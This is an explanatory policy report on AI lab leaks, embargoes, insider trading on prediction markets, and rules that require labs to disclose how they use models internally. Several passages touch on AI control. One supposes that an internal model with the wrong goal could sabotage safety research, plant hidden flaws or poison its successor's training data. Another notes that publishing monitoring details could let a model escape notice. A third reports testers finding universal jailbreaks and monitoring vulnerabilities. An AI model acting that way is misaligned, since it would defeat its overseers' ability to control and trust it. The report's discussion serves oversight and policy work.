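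Anthropic's next leak exposed source code, the version of a program that people write and read. On 31 March 2026, Nolan reported that the company had exposed about 500,000 lines of code, in roughly 1,900 files, for its programming tool, Claude Code. The leak first became public in a post on X. Anthropic apparently meant to upload only the finished version, which computers run, to NPM, a platform where developers share software, but it uploaded all the original code. A better default would not have prevented this leak.

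The files included the harness that gives Claude its tools, instructions and guardrails, which competitors could study to improve their own products. Roy Paz, one of the researchers who had found the Mythos drafts, thought the code could also help sophisticated attackers look for ways around safeguards. The files did not include the model's weights, and Anthropic said they held no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan called this leak potentially more damaging than the earlier one. That seems right, because good engineering stays useful to rivals for longer than a draft announcement, which loses most of its value to them once the model launches.

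A release check could have caught the mistake. Before each release, a program can compare the files in the package with a list of the files that customers need, and block any others from being published. Paz believed that someone had taken a shortcut past Anthropic's normal safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards need work, because staff followed them and still published the code. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had exposed an early version of Claude Code in a similar way in February 2025, then taken the code down. The company blamed human error for both of its leaks in March 2026 and promised measures to prevent another.

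The code also contained the name Capybara, which readers already knew from the Mythos drafts, and Paz took it as further evidence that a launch was coming. If Anthropic had used separate code names in its software and its marketing drafts, outsiders would have found it harder to connect the two leaks. A lab could also give each partner a different name for the same model, so that a leaked name would point to its source. But extra names cause confusion, and Anthropic mixed up the names in its drafts even with only two in use.

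### Partners and embargoes

Labs normally share launch information with partners under an embargo, which is an agreement not to publish it before a set time.

On 7 August 2025 GitHub published its announcement of GPT-5 before OpenAI launched the model. The post described the model and its four variants, and GitHub later withdrew it, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5 leaks, hinting at better math and coding abilities* (2025). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's new GPT-5 models announced early by GitHub* quoted an archived copy, in which GitHub said the model had "enhanced agentic capabilities", meaning it was better at carrying out long tasks by itself.

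The leak did little harm because OpenAI had already scheduled a livestream for 10 a.m. Pacific time that day, and almost everyone expected it to be about GPT-5. ITdaily guessed, without giving evidence, that GitHub had misread the embargo, but someone could just as easily have scheduled the post for the wrong hour.

Clear terms make both mistakes less likely. An embargo should state the exact time and time zone, whom to call with questions and what happens if the launch slips. A technical safeguard would be more reliable, such as keeping the partner's page hidden until its system detects that customers can use the model. The lab can also withhold information a partner doesn't need. GitHub had to know about the variants to offer them, but many partners can prepare with a placeholder name and no benchmark scores.

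### How many people should have access

Some leaks are deliberate. In the filing for its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic warned that insiders could misuse their access, that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, and that people could seek jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The obvious defence is to show secret material only to people who need it.

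A simple calculation gives an idea of what this can achieve. Assume that each person who has seen a document has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. (The figure is invented.) Each person then has a 99.5% chance of keeping quiet. To find the chance that everyone keeps quiet, multiply 0.995 by itself once for each person. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak:

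200 people: 1 − 0.995^200 = 0.63, or 63%

50 people: 1 − 0.995^50 = 0.22, or 22%

Even if almost everybody is trustworthy, a secret that 200 people share will probably get out within a year. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in that time, the chance of a leak is about 63%. How long the secret must be kept matters as much as how many people know it. If the lab launches the model after three months, each person's risk falls to about 0.125%, and the chance of a leak falls to 22%. A lab that can launch sooner may therefore not need to restrict access so tightly.

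The weakest assumption here is that each person's decision to leak is independent. Colleagues attend the same meetings and read the same test results, so an event that upsets one of them may upset many. If nobody would leak in nine years out of ten, but a bitter dispute over safety raised everyone's chance to 5% in the tenth, each person's average chance would still be 0.5% a year. But the overall chance of a leak in any given year would be about 10% with 200 people and 9% with 50, so restricting access would barely reduce the risk, and the lab would do better to resolve the dispute.

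The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, but a few people may account for most of the risk, and they may be among the 50 who keep their access. It leaves out accidents like the one that exposed the Mythos drafts. A smaller group may also deter leakers, because a leaker is easier to identify among five suspects, but employees who have lost access may resent it and look for other ways to be heard.

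Restricting access also reduces scrutiny, and the same formula can roughly estimate by how much. If a safety report contains an error and each reader has a 2% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of 200 readers notices is 98%. With 50 readers, it is 64%. The true loss depends on whom the lab excludes, because one specialist may be more useful than a hundred casual readers. A lab that hides a worrying result from most of its staff also hides it from people who might correct it or suggest a solution.

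A reasonable compromise is to share safety findings widely inside the company while restricting launch dates, prices and technical details that would help attackers. This carries a risk, because a worried employee is much more likely to leak safety findings than prices.

### Responding to a leak

A lab's most urgent job after learning of a leak is to block further access to the material, as Anthropic did with its file store after Fortune contacted the company. The lab has to restrict the files themselves, because a file may still open at its own address after the page that links to it is hidden. If the leak includes passwords or access keys, the lab also has to replace them, because anyone who copied them can still use them.

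Before staff delete or edit anything, they should save the exposed files, the settings and the access logs, and switch off any automatic deletion of logs. This usually takes minutes, and the logs may be the only way to learn how long the files were exposed and who downloaded them. A lab that overwrites its public code to hide a model's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, should also keep a private copy of the original.

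The lab then has to decide whether to confirm the leak. Someone who knows the project should first check whether the document is genuine and which version it is. If the lab keeps projects secret from its own staff, the press office may not know the model exists, and a spokesperson could deny a real document in good faith and later look dishonest.

Next, the lab should correct any important errors. If the leaked figures are out of date, it can give the new ones and explain what changed. Google did not explain why it changed one of GPT-5.1's scores after the Gemini 3 Pro leak, so readers had to guess. A lab should correct flattering errors as readily as damaging ones, or people will reasonably discount its corrections.

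A lab should directly notify employees if a leak exposes their private information. One of the exposed Anthropic files, for example, had a title about an employee's parental leave. The lab should also tell outside testers if a leak includes their unpublished findings. It may have to notify regulators if the leak involves personal data or stolen weights, and it should check quickly because the law may set a deadline.

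Finally, the lab should investigate how the material got out so it can fix the cause. Punishing an employee for forgetting a setting mostly teaches colleagues to hide their mistakes. A deliberate leak calls for more care, because the law protects some employees who report dangers to officials. An investigator who searches everyone's messages for contact with outsiders could find a protected report while looking for a leak to the press. If the lab then fired the person who made the report, it might have to prove in court that it would have fired them even without the report.

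Investigations are safer when they start with the leaked file and find out who opened or copied that version. Investigators can exclude contacts with regulators and lawyers from their searches. Someone other than the suspect's managers should decide on any punishment, because the suspect may have been reporting those managers' conduct.

### Confirmation, silence and removal

Confirming a leaked document settles whether it is real and lets the lab add context. But it can make everything else in the document look official, including plans the lab has dropped. It also gives the press more to report, as when Anthropic confirmed that Mythos existed and called it a "step change".

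Silence avoids these problems, but it only works if the lab is silent about false rumours too. Suppose half the rumours about a lab are true, and the lab never comments on those but denies four out of five of the false ones. Out of 100 rumours, 50 true ones and 10 false ones would get no comment, so a reporter who heard "no comment" could conclude that the rumour was 83% likely to be true. To avoid giving reporters this clue, the lab would have to leave damaging false rumours uncorrected. Other people would then supply their own answers, as they did with the mistaken claim that GPT-5.4 could handle two million tokens.

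Removing leaked material helps most when few people have copied it, or when each new reader adds to the harm, as with personal data. It rarely makes the information secret again. Archived copies of GitHub's GPT-5 post and the Gemini 3 Pro model card were still available months after the originals were removed. Deleting a file can also draw attention to it and make forgery easier, because readers can no longer compare a doctored screenshot with the original.

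When many people have already seen a genuine document, the lab's best choice is usually to confirm it briefly, give its date, and identify which parts are outdated. Silence makes more sense for vague rumours about future plans, which may change several times before a launch.

### When a lab's shares are traded

Anthropic wasn't a listed company when the Mythos drafts and Claude Code's source code leaked. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The company now has to think about investors whenever it responds to a leak.

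Much depends on whether the leak contains material non-public information. A small change in a benchmark score probably isn't material, but the failure of a flagship model could well be, especially at Anthropic, which relies on its models far more than Google does.

A US rule called Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") bars companies from tipping off favoured investors. Its main provision, *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure* (eCFR), applies when a company, or someone acting on its behalf, gives material non-public information to brokers, investment advisers, funds or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is intentional, the company must publish the information at the same time.

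If the disclosure is unintentional, the company must publish the information promptly. Under eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions*, this means as soon as reasonably practicable after a senior official learns of the disclosure, and no later than 24 hours afterwards or the start of the next day's trading, whichever comes later. For example, if a director learned on Friday evening that a colleague had accidentally told a fund manager an important test result, the company would have until Monday morning.

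Most leaks fall outside Regulation FD. Journalists are not among the recipients it covers, and an employee who discloses information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence does not count as acting for the company. The same is true of senior officials who speak to investors without authorisation, according to a 2009 answer from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100*, although they may be liable under insider-trading law. The regulation also exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, which gives labs another reason to put embargoes in writing.

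The rule matters more once a lab starts answering questions about a leak. If a fund manager asked Anthropic's head of investor relations about a leaked table, and she privately confirmed the scores, she might be intentionally giving one investor material information. In that case, Anthropic would have to give everyone else that information at the same time.

Exchange rules cover leaks more directly. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to disclose material information promptly, with some exceptions. For example, a company may be able to stay silent about an event if it can keep the matter confidential and an immediate announcement would harm its legitimate plans. After a leak, the matter is no longer confidential, so the company no longer qualifies for this exception. If rumours, unusual trading or an outside source indicate that investors have learned of a development, the company may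 have to make a clear public announcement, even if its board has not yet considered the matter.

Nasdaq also advises that it may be appropriate to deny a false rumour that is likely to affect trading. The wording leaves companies some discretion, so Anthropic doesn't have to answer every rumour on X. But a blanket "no comment" policy is harder to defend than it was when the company was private.

If drafts like those for Mythos leaked during a trading day now, Anthropic would probably have to give Nasdaq at least ten minutes' notice before making a formal statement, because new products are on the exchange's list of events that can require it. Nasdaq might then halt trading, normally for half an hour, so that investors could read the news before buying or selling. A comment to one magazine might not reach enough of the public to satisfy the rules. Anthropic also could not safely argue that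 having the drafts on its website had already made them public, because Nasdaq warns that a website posting may not be sufficient disclosure by itself.

A news report about an unreleased model can also lead to a lawsuit. On 2 October 2026, a shareholder, Chris Stewart, filed a proposed class action against Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026), the case concerns two statements by Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In May he asked a conference audience to "give us until next month" for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and on 3 June he told investors he expected it that month. Stewart alleges that Alphabet failed to disclose disappointing training results. He says the problem became public on 16 July, when Bloomberg reported that the model was months late.

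Bot Mutiny is a little-known outlet, but Varona (2026) also reported the filing and its central allegation in *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*. No court has tested the claims. Much would depend on what Pichai knew when he spoke, because a missed deadline isn't fraud in itself and an executive can sincerely expect a launch that later slips. Leaked test results could be important evidence if they are dated. A lab that has given investors a launch date should therefore reconsider it whenever tests go badly, without waiting for a reporter to find out.

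### Trading and betting on secrets

Employees could also use unpublished test results to make money. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) prohibits buying or selling a company's shares on the basis of material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. The SEC explained when adopting the rule that a person trades "on the basis of" information if she is aware of it when she trades, with defences for some cases where it clearly played no part in her decision. An engineer who read an alarming evaluation and then sold her shares could not defend herself simply by saying she had needed the money. A companion SEC rule covers secrets that people learn from relatives or through other personal relationships.

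Anthropic already faces this risk. The Straits Times reports that the terms of its IPO let certain employees and insiders sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading. Many listed companies let staff trade only at set times, such as shortly after financial results come out. A lab might also need to stop staff from trading while it tests an important model.

A stranger who found the Mythos drafts in an open file store and traded on them would probably not have broken the rule, because she owed Anthropic no duty. An employee who had read the drafts and bet against cybersecurity companies would be a harder case, because she would have abused Anthropic's trust but traded other companies' shares.

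Insiders can also bet on a launch directly. On prediction markets like Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a lab releasing a model by the end of June. When a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, traders think the chance is roughly 40%. An employee who knew the model would be ready could buy the contract and more than double her money. Her purchases would push up the price, which would leak the date even if she told no one. An employee with the power to delay the launch could bet against an on-time release and then cause the delay.

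In February 2026, Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* cited a WIRED report that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, had identified 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events across 60 accounts. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser.

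These patterns are suggestive, but anyone who searches enough bets after an event will find some that look remarkably well timed. OpenAI did not identify the employee or describe the trades, so it isn't clear whether the employee made any of the suspicious bets.

Prosecutors have since brought a related case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, charging him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused him of using confidential business information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on who would top Google's annual list of searches.

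The case matters for AI labs because the prosecutors' reasons for treating the list as confidential would apply equally well to a model's release date. They argue that early disclosure could reduce media interest and the value of a coordinated launch, according to *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise.

Prosecutors also say that Google restricted access to the results and that its internal tool carried a "Google Confidential" banner. However, a Google spokesperson told Axios (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026) that the tool was available to all employees. Information can be confidential even if a whole company can see it, but such wide access makes it harder for the company to argue that it guarded the secret carefully. In September Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges,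 according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), so the legal position remains uncertain. Meanwhile, labs can ban such bets in their own policies, as OpenAI has.

### The fall in Anthropic's shares

IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83 before trading opened on 24 November, the day of the Axios report. The timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the fall.

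The shares were already close to the offer price. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and dropped by as much as 14% the next day, touching $83, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026). When The Straits Times published its article on 24 November, they were down 5.4% at $82.78, which implies a close of about $87.50 the day before. A fall of just over 5%, much smaller than the drop four days earlier, was therefore enough to take them below the offer price.

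There was also plenty of other news. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the exchange, had just finished its worst week in more than six years. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley, the bank responsible for steadying the price after the debut, had closed the position it held for that purpose. A filing late on 23 November showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks running the offering.

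On the same day, the chipmaker Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang strongly advocates models that anyone can download, which compete with Anthropic's. AI-related shares led a broad rally after his return, but Anthropic's were not part of it. This suggests that something specific to Anthropic was holding its shares back, and the Axios report is one of several possible causes.

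An event study can't show whether the Axios article caused the fall in Anthropic's shares, because they had traded for only three days, too few to show how they usually move with the market. The exact times of the fall and the article's publication would be more useful. If the shares fell below $83 before Axios published, the article can't have caused that fall unless someone traded on it in advance. If they fell within minutes after publication, it would be much more reasonable to suspect a connection.

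## What regulators can require so that less depends on leaks

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company published the model's system card, and most of what the public learned about the model in that time came from a leak. The law did little to inform the public because most reporting duties begin when a lab releases a model, and by then the lab may have been using it internally for weeks or months.

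### Why release is a late point to start

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires a lab to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic could therefore give outside testers access to Mythos Preview without publishing a report. Opening it to partners on 7 April probably did count as deployment, because they were using it to protect their own software. A lab that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report about it.

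The report also leaves out much of what people look for in a leak. It must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A lab with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specifically require benchmark scores, a comparison with rival models or an account of how the model behaved while staff were using it.

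*AI Behind Closed Doors*, the 2025 primer by Stix and co-authors, argued for governing models while they are still internal. Charnock and colleagues draw on it for several of the risks they list. A model that does a lab's own research may have access to the weights of other models and to the systems that train them. If it pursued the wrong goal, it could tamper with safety research, put hidden flaws in code or poison the training data for its successor. A rule that applied only from release would come too late, since the released model might be the damaged successor. A few insiders could also misuse a very capable system with nobody outside watching. Stix and co-authors proposed regular reporting on internal models, together with outside evaluations or oversight bodies.

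The strength of this argument depends on how likely such tampering is, and nobody has good figures. Release brings its own dangers, because millions of strangers can then try to misuse the model, while an internal model has a limited number of users whom the lab can identify. The argument is therefore a good reason to add duties before release, but it does little to justify relaxing those that apply afterwards.

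### What three sets of rules require

California, New York and the European Union all make labs report something about internal use of their models. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

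| Rules | What labs must report | When | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab sets | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, as the public-records law does not apply |
| California | Critical safety incidents, including those in internal use | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police | At most, anonymised totals in a yearly report |
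| California | A safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights | Yearly review, with major changes published within 30 days | The public | The framework, minus any redactions |
| New York | Similar summaries and incident reports | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule, incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not the summaries, which are confidential |
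| European Union | How a model has been and will be used, including to build, oversee or test other models; serious incidents | Use before the model goes on the market, incidents within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | European AI Office | Usually nothing, as the reports go to the regulator |

New York took most of its law from California. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' safety frameworks and transparency reports identical, so labs can presumably make the same redactions in both. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the quarterly summary in wording that also closely follows California's. But New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, so a lab covered by both laws will in practice have to meet New York's.

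New York may also be more flexible. Its new office can write rules to implement the Act, as IRMI notes, and might use them to specify what a summary must contain. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a narrower power to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own.

The European Code is the most direct in requiring labs to report what a model has been doing internally. But the requirement applies to reports on models that are going on the market, so a lab that kept a model to itself might never have to disclose this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European disclosures go to regulators, whereas California requires labs to publish their transparency reports online.

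A Californian lab may redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. For example, the lab might note that it removed the results of a hacking test because they could help attackers. A journalist or legislator would then know what to ask about.

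### What the rules would have caught

The Mythos case gives a rough idea of how slow a three-monthly report can be. Anthropic's staff had wide access for 42 days before the system card came out, and three months is about 91 days. If the reporting dates had nothing to do with the model's schedule, the chance that one of them fell in those six weeks would be:

42/91 = 0.46, or 46%

So it is slightly more likely than not that no summary would have been due in that time. Even if one had been due, only state officials would have read it.

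Incident reports come faster, but the definition of an incident is narrow. A near miss that harms nobody doesn't count, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. If an internal model deleted a team's files and staff restored them within the hour, the lab would probably not have to report it, even though other labs could learn from it.

The summaries could also lack detail. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify how long the summary should be or which tests it should cover. A lab could send two cautious paragraphs and arguably comply. Charnock and colleagues also complain that SB 53 and the European Code leave open what labs should disclose about internal use and how much of it should be public.

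### A fuller set of questions

To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four categories. The table gives one example from each.

| Category | What the lab would disclose | Benefit | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research | Outsiders can spot a sudden jump in ability | Demanding tests are expensive and hard to run reliably | Test only major new versions, or every 90 days if that is sooner |
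| Usage | The share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Shows how far an error might spread before anyone noticed | Rivals learn how the lab works, and a low figure looks bad | Publish a general summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab tested whether a model could fool its monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses that the lab missed | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to escape notice | Publish a general account and send the details through secure channels |
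| Governance | Roughly how many employees can use internal models, and how senior they are | Shows how concentrated control over the models is | May expose weak controls and discourage the lab from looking for more | Let outsiders review the details confidentially |

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in AI companies' safety measures. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that work on many forbidden requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

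Some of this information is much safer to publish than the rest. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A lab can explain that it trains a model on a written set of principles without helping an attacker much, but it can't publish the details of its monitoring as safely.

Embarrassment is harder to deal with. A confidential report spares a lab bad headlines, but the regulator may still conclude that its practices are inadequate. That hurts the lab, but it is a weak argument against the report, since finding inadequate practices is one of the main reasons to ask for it. A subtler problem is that a lab with weak controls might point to a competitor with weaker ones and decide it needn't improve.

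For labs that find the full list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

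Anthropic claimed in the leaked Mythos drafts that the model was far ahead in cybersecurity, which partly answered the question about abilities. The passages Fortune quoted didn't help answer the other three questions. A short official report could have given the public more information than the leak did, without the advertising.

A required report could also have come sooner than the leak. Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever a lab's use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Giving staff wide access to a much stronger model on 24 February would surely have qualified, and the leak came 30 days later. They also prefer a regular standalone report to a section in each system card, because a system card normally comes out with a release and may not cover work unrelated to the released model.

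The weak point is the word "significantly", because the lab would decide what it means. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal by Delaney and co-authors to link reports to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The lab would update its report whenever a change invalidated the published argument. For example, if the safety case relied on a human approving every change to the code, letting the model make changes alone would require an update. This test is clearer, but such changes may be frequent, and labs might rush the reports or write them badly.

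Charnock and colleagues also don't estimate what these requirements would cost. They expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a lab has to inventory its internal models, and later reports to be cheaper because labs already run many of the tests. That sounds plausible for a company the size of Google, but a regulator would want figures before imposing the full list on a smaller lab.

### What labs disclose by choice

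Labs already volunteer some of this information. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview and reported that staff were on average four times as productive when they used the model. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. It has also described how it watches its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment.

These disclosures are valuable, and some of them don't flatter the company. But the lab chose the evidence every time, and some of it was much easier for outsiders to check than the rest. Nobody outside Anthropic could test the productivity figure without studying its staff at work, but the AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests on Mythos Preview, so the public has better evidence of the model's hacking ability than of its usefulness in research.

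Mathematics is unusual because if a lab publishes a proof by an unreleased model, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician reportedly presented, experts can check every step without access to the model. But they can't tell from the proof how often the model fails. If the model solved 10 of 1,000 open problems and the lab published only those 10 proofs, every published proof would be correct, but the model's success rate would be 1%. To judge the model's ability, readers would also need the full list of problems it attempted and some idea of how much human help it had.

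The best voluntary example so far is METR's joint assessment of internal models at four labs, which Charnock and colleagues call the first to cover several companies. METR could examine the models itself, so its findings are harder to dismiss as marketing. A legal duty to participate would stop a lab from dropping out next time because it disliked the conclusions.

### The unpublished American framework

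Governments can also keep information about unreleased models secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that created a voluntary process in which labs can let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Mondaq attributes the change of policy to models, including Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

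The public learned from three unnamed sources, cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that the White House had finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but did not plan to publish it. Officials went through it with selected companies, while other companies, researchers and American allies had to guess what it contained. The order requires the tests of advanced hacking ability to be classified and does not require the framework to be published.

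CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of the reviews or say which companies had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found problems or what OpenAI changed as a result.

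On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought the complete text and information about the participants, terms and legal authority. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on 17 August without agreeing to speed up the request or setting a date, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group appealed the next day.

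Protect Democracy then sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that officials were applying the framework in secret, under unknown legal authority, while two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing some of the largest share offerings in history. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also questions whether the process is voluntary, and claims that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. The group is a party to the case, and nobody can test that claim without seeing the framework's text.

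The government soon released 132 pages of records, nearly all of them redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, received the pages from Protect Democracy, which has the full file on its website. He could learn little from them except that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

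In September the two sides agreed on producing documents, but the government then declined to hand over the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A more detailed account from the little-known outlet Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

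The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the public learned more about the framework from that brief list than from the 132 redacted pages. Bot Mutiny learned from it that the framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The list also includes 28 other records, mostly emails to labs, that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government argues that these names come from the labs' confidential customer lists. It cites national security, among other grounds, for withholding the framework itself.

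The White House has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that it told reporters security tests could contain classified information, and that it need not broadcast even unclassified material. If the exact test questions became public, a lab could train its model to pass the tests, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack American officials worry about.

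That argument is much weaker for the rules of the process. Knowing which models need testing, how long a review can last or which law authorises it doesn't help a lab cheat on a test. The government says it can't separate even one sentence of the seven pages from the sensitive parts. A court may eventually decide whether that is right, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed.

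### Objections to earlier disclosure

Some labs are understandably reluctant to report early. The details of a training method can be very valuable to a rival, and a lab would permanently lose its advantage if an official report disclosed them. Redacting public documents avoids much of this risk, and a regulator can receive the withheld details in confidence.

But confidential reports can leak too. Virginia's AI Task Force plans to ask companies for the confidential briefings and reports they have given to New York's financial regulator and the European AI Office, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). Reusing these reports is sensible because it saves labs from writing everything twice, but each new agency that holds a copy is another possible source of leaks. SB 53 is meant to limit this risk by restricting reports on internal use to officials with a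 specific need to see them. Labs and regulators can also leave out anything an official doesn't need, such as the exact wording of a successful attack.

Early reports could also push rivals to speed up, perhaps by cutting short their own safety testing. Confidentiality helps here too, and so would a short delay before publication. But secrecy might also make the pressure worse, because executives who can't see a rival's progress may assume it is far ahead. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

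A more serious difficulty is that early results can mislead. Mythos Preview's hacking ability improved so much between its early version and the one partners received in April that a score published in February could have made the model look less dangerous than it soon became. Early tests can also exaggerate a problem that the lab fixes within days. The lab should label every figure with a date and model version, and update it when a new version performs significantly differently. While results are still changing every week, it may be better to publish a plain statement, such as "better than our public models at finding software flaws", and give the provisional scores only to the regulator.

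A drawback of confidential reporting is that the public has to trust the lab to tell the truth and officials to read the reports, understand them and act. A company could understate its risks if nobody can check them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think labs have little incentive to do so because their published safety frameworks create a written record that could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic, because a framework describes what a lab intends to do, and a false report on what it did may never come to light unless an employee speaks up. SB 53's ban on false statements also exempts those that a lab made reasonably and in good faith.

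Outside evaluators are the most promising way to reduce dependence on leaks. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to clear standards and independent experts check their safety claims. They also recommended safe harbours, which legally protect outsiders who test models responsibly. SB 53 requires large labs to explain how they use third parties to assess risk, but does not directly require them to give any third party access.

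An evaluator who can examine a lab's models only by invitation may hesitate to criticise that lab. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators, giving them a right to see internal models and paying them from a fee charged to all large labs. The evaluators would sign confidentiality agreements, publish their main conclusions and give the details to the regulator. Readers still couldn't check the technical evidence themselves, but they would be relying on the evaluators instead of the company that made the model.

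### Proposals in Congress

Federal law may soon go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would require broader reporting of safety incidents. It would also set rules on disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop new models while people do little of the work. Because that work happens inside labs, the requirements could apply to models that are never released to the public.

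The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, but she may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and their plans for oversight include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has called for mandatory incident reporting and for the government to have the power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. To use that power well, officials would need reliable information about a model before its release.
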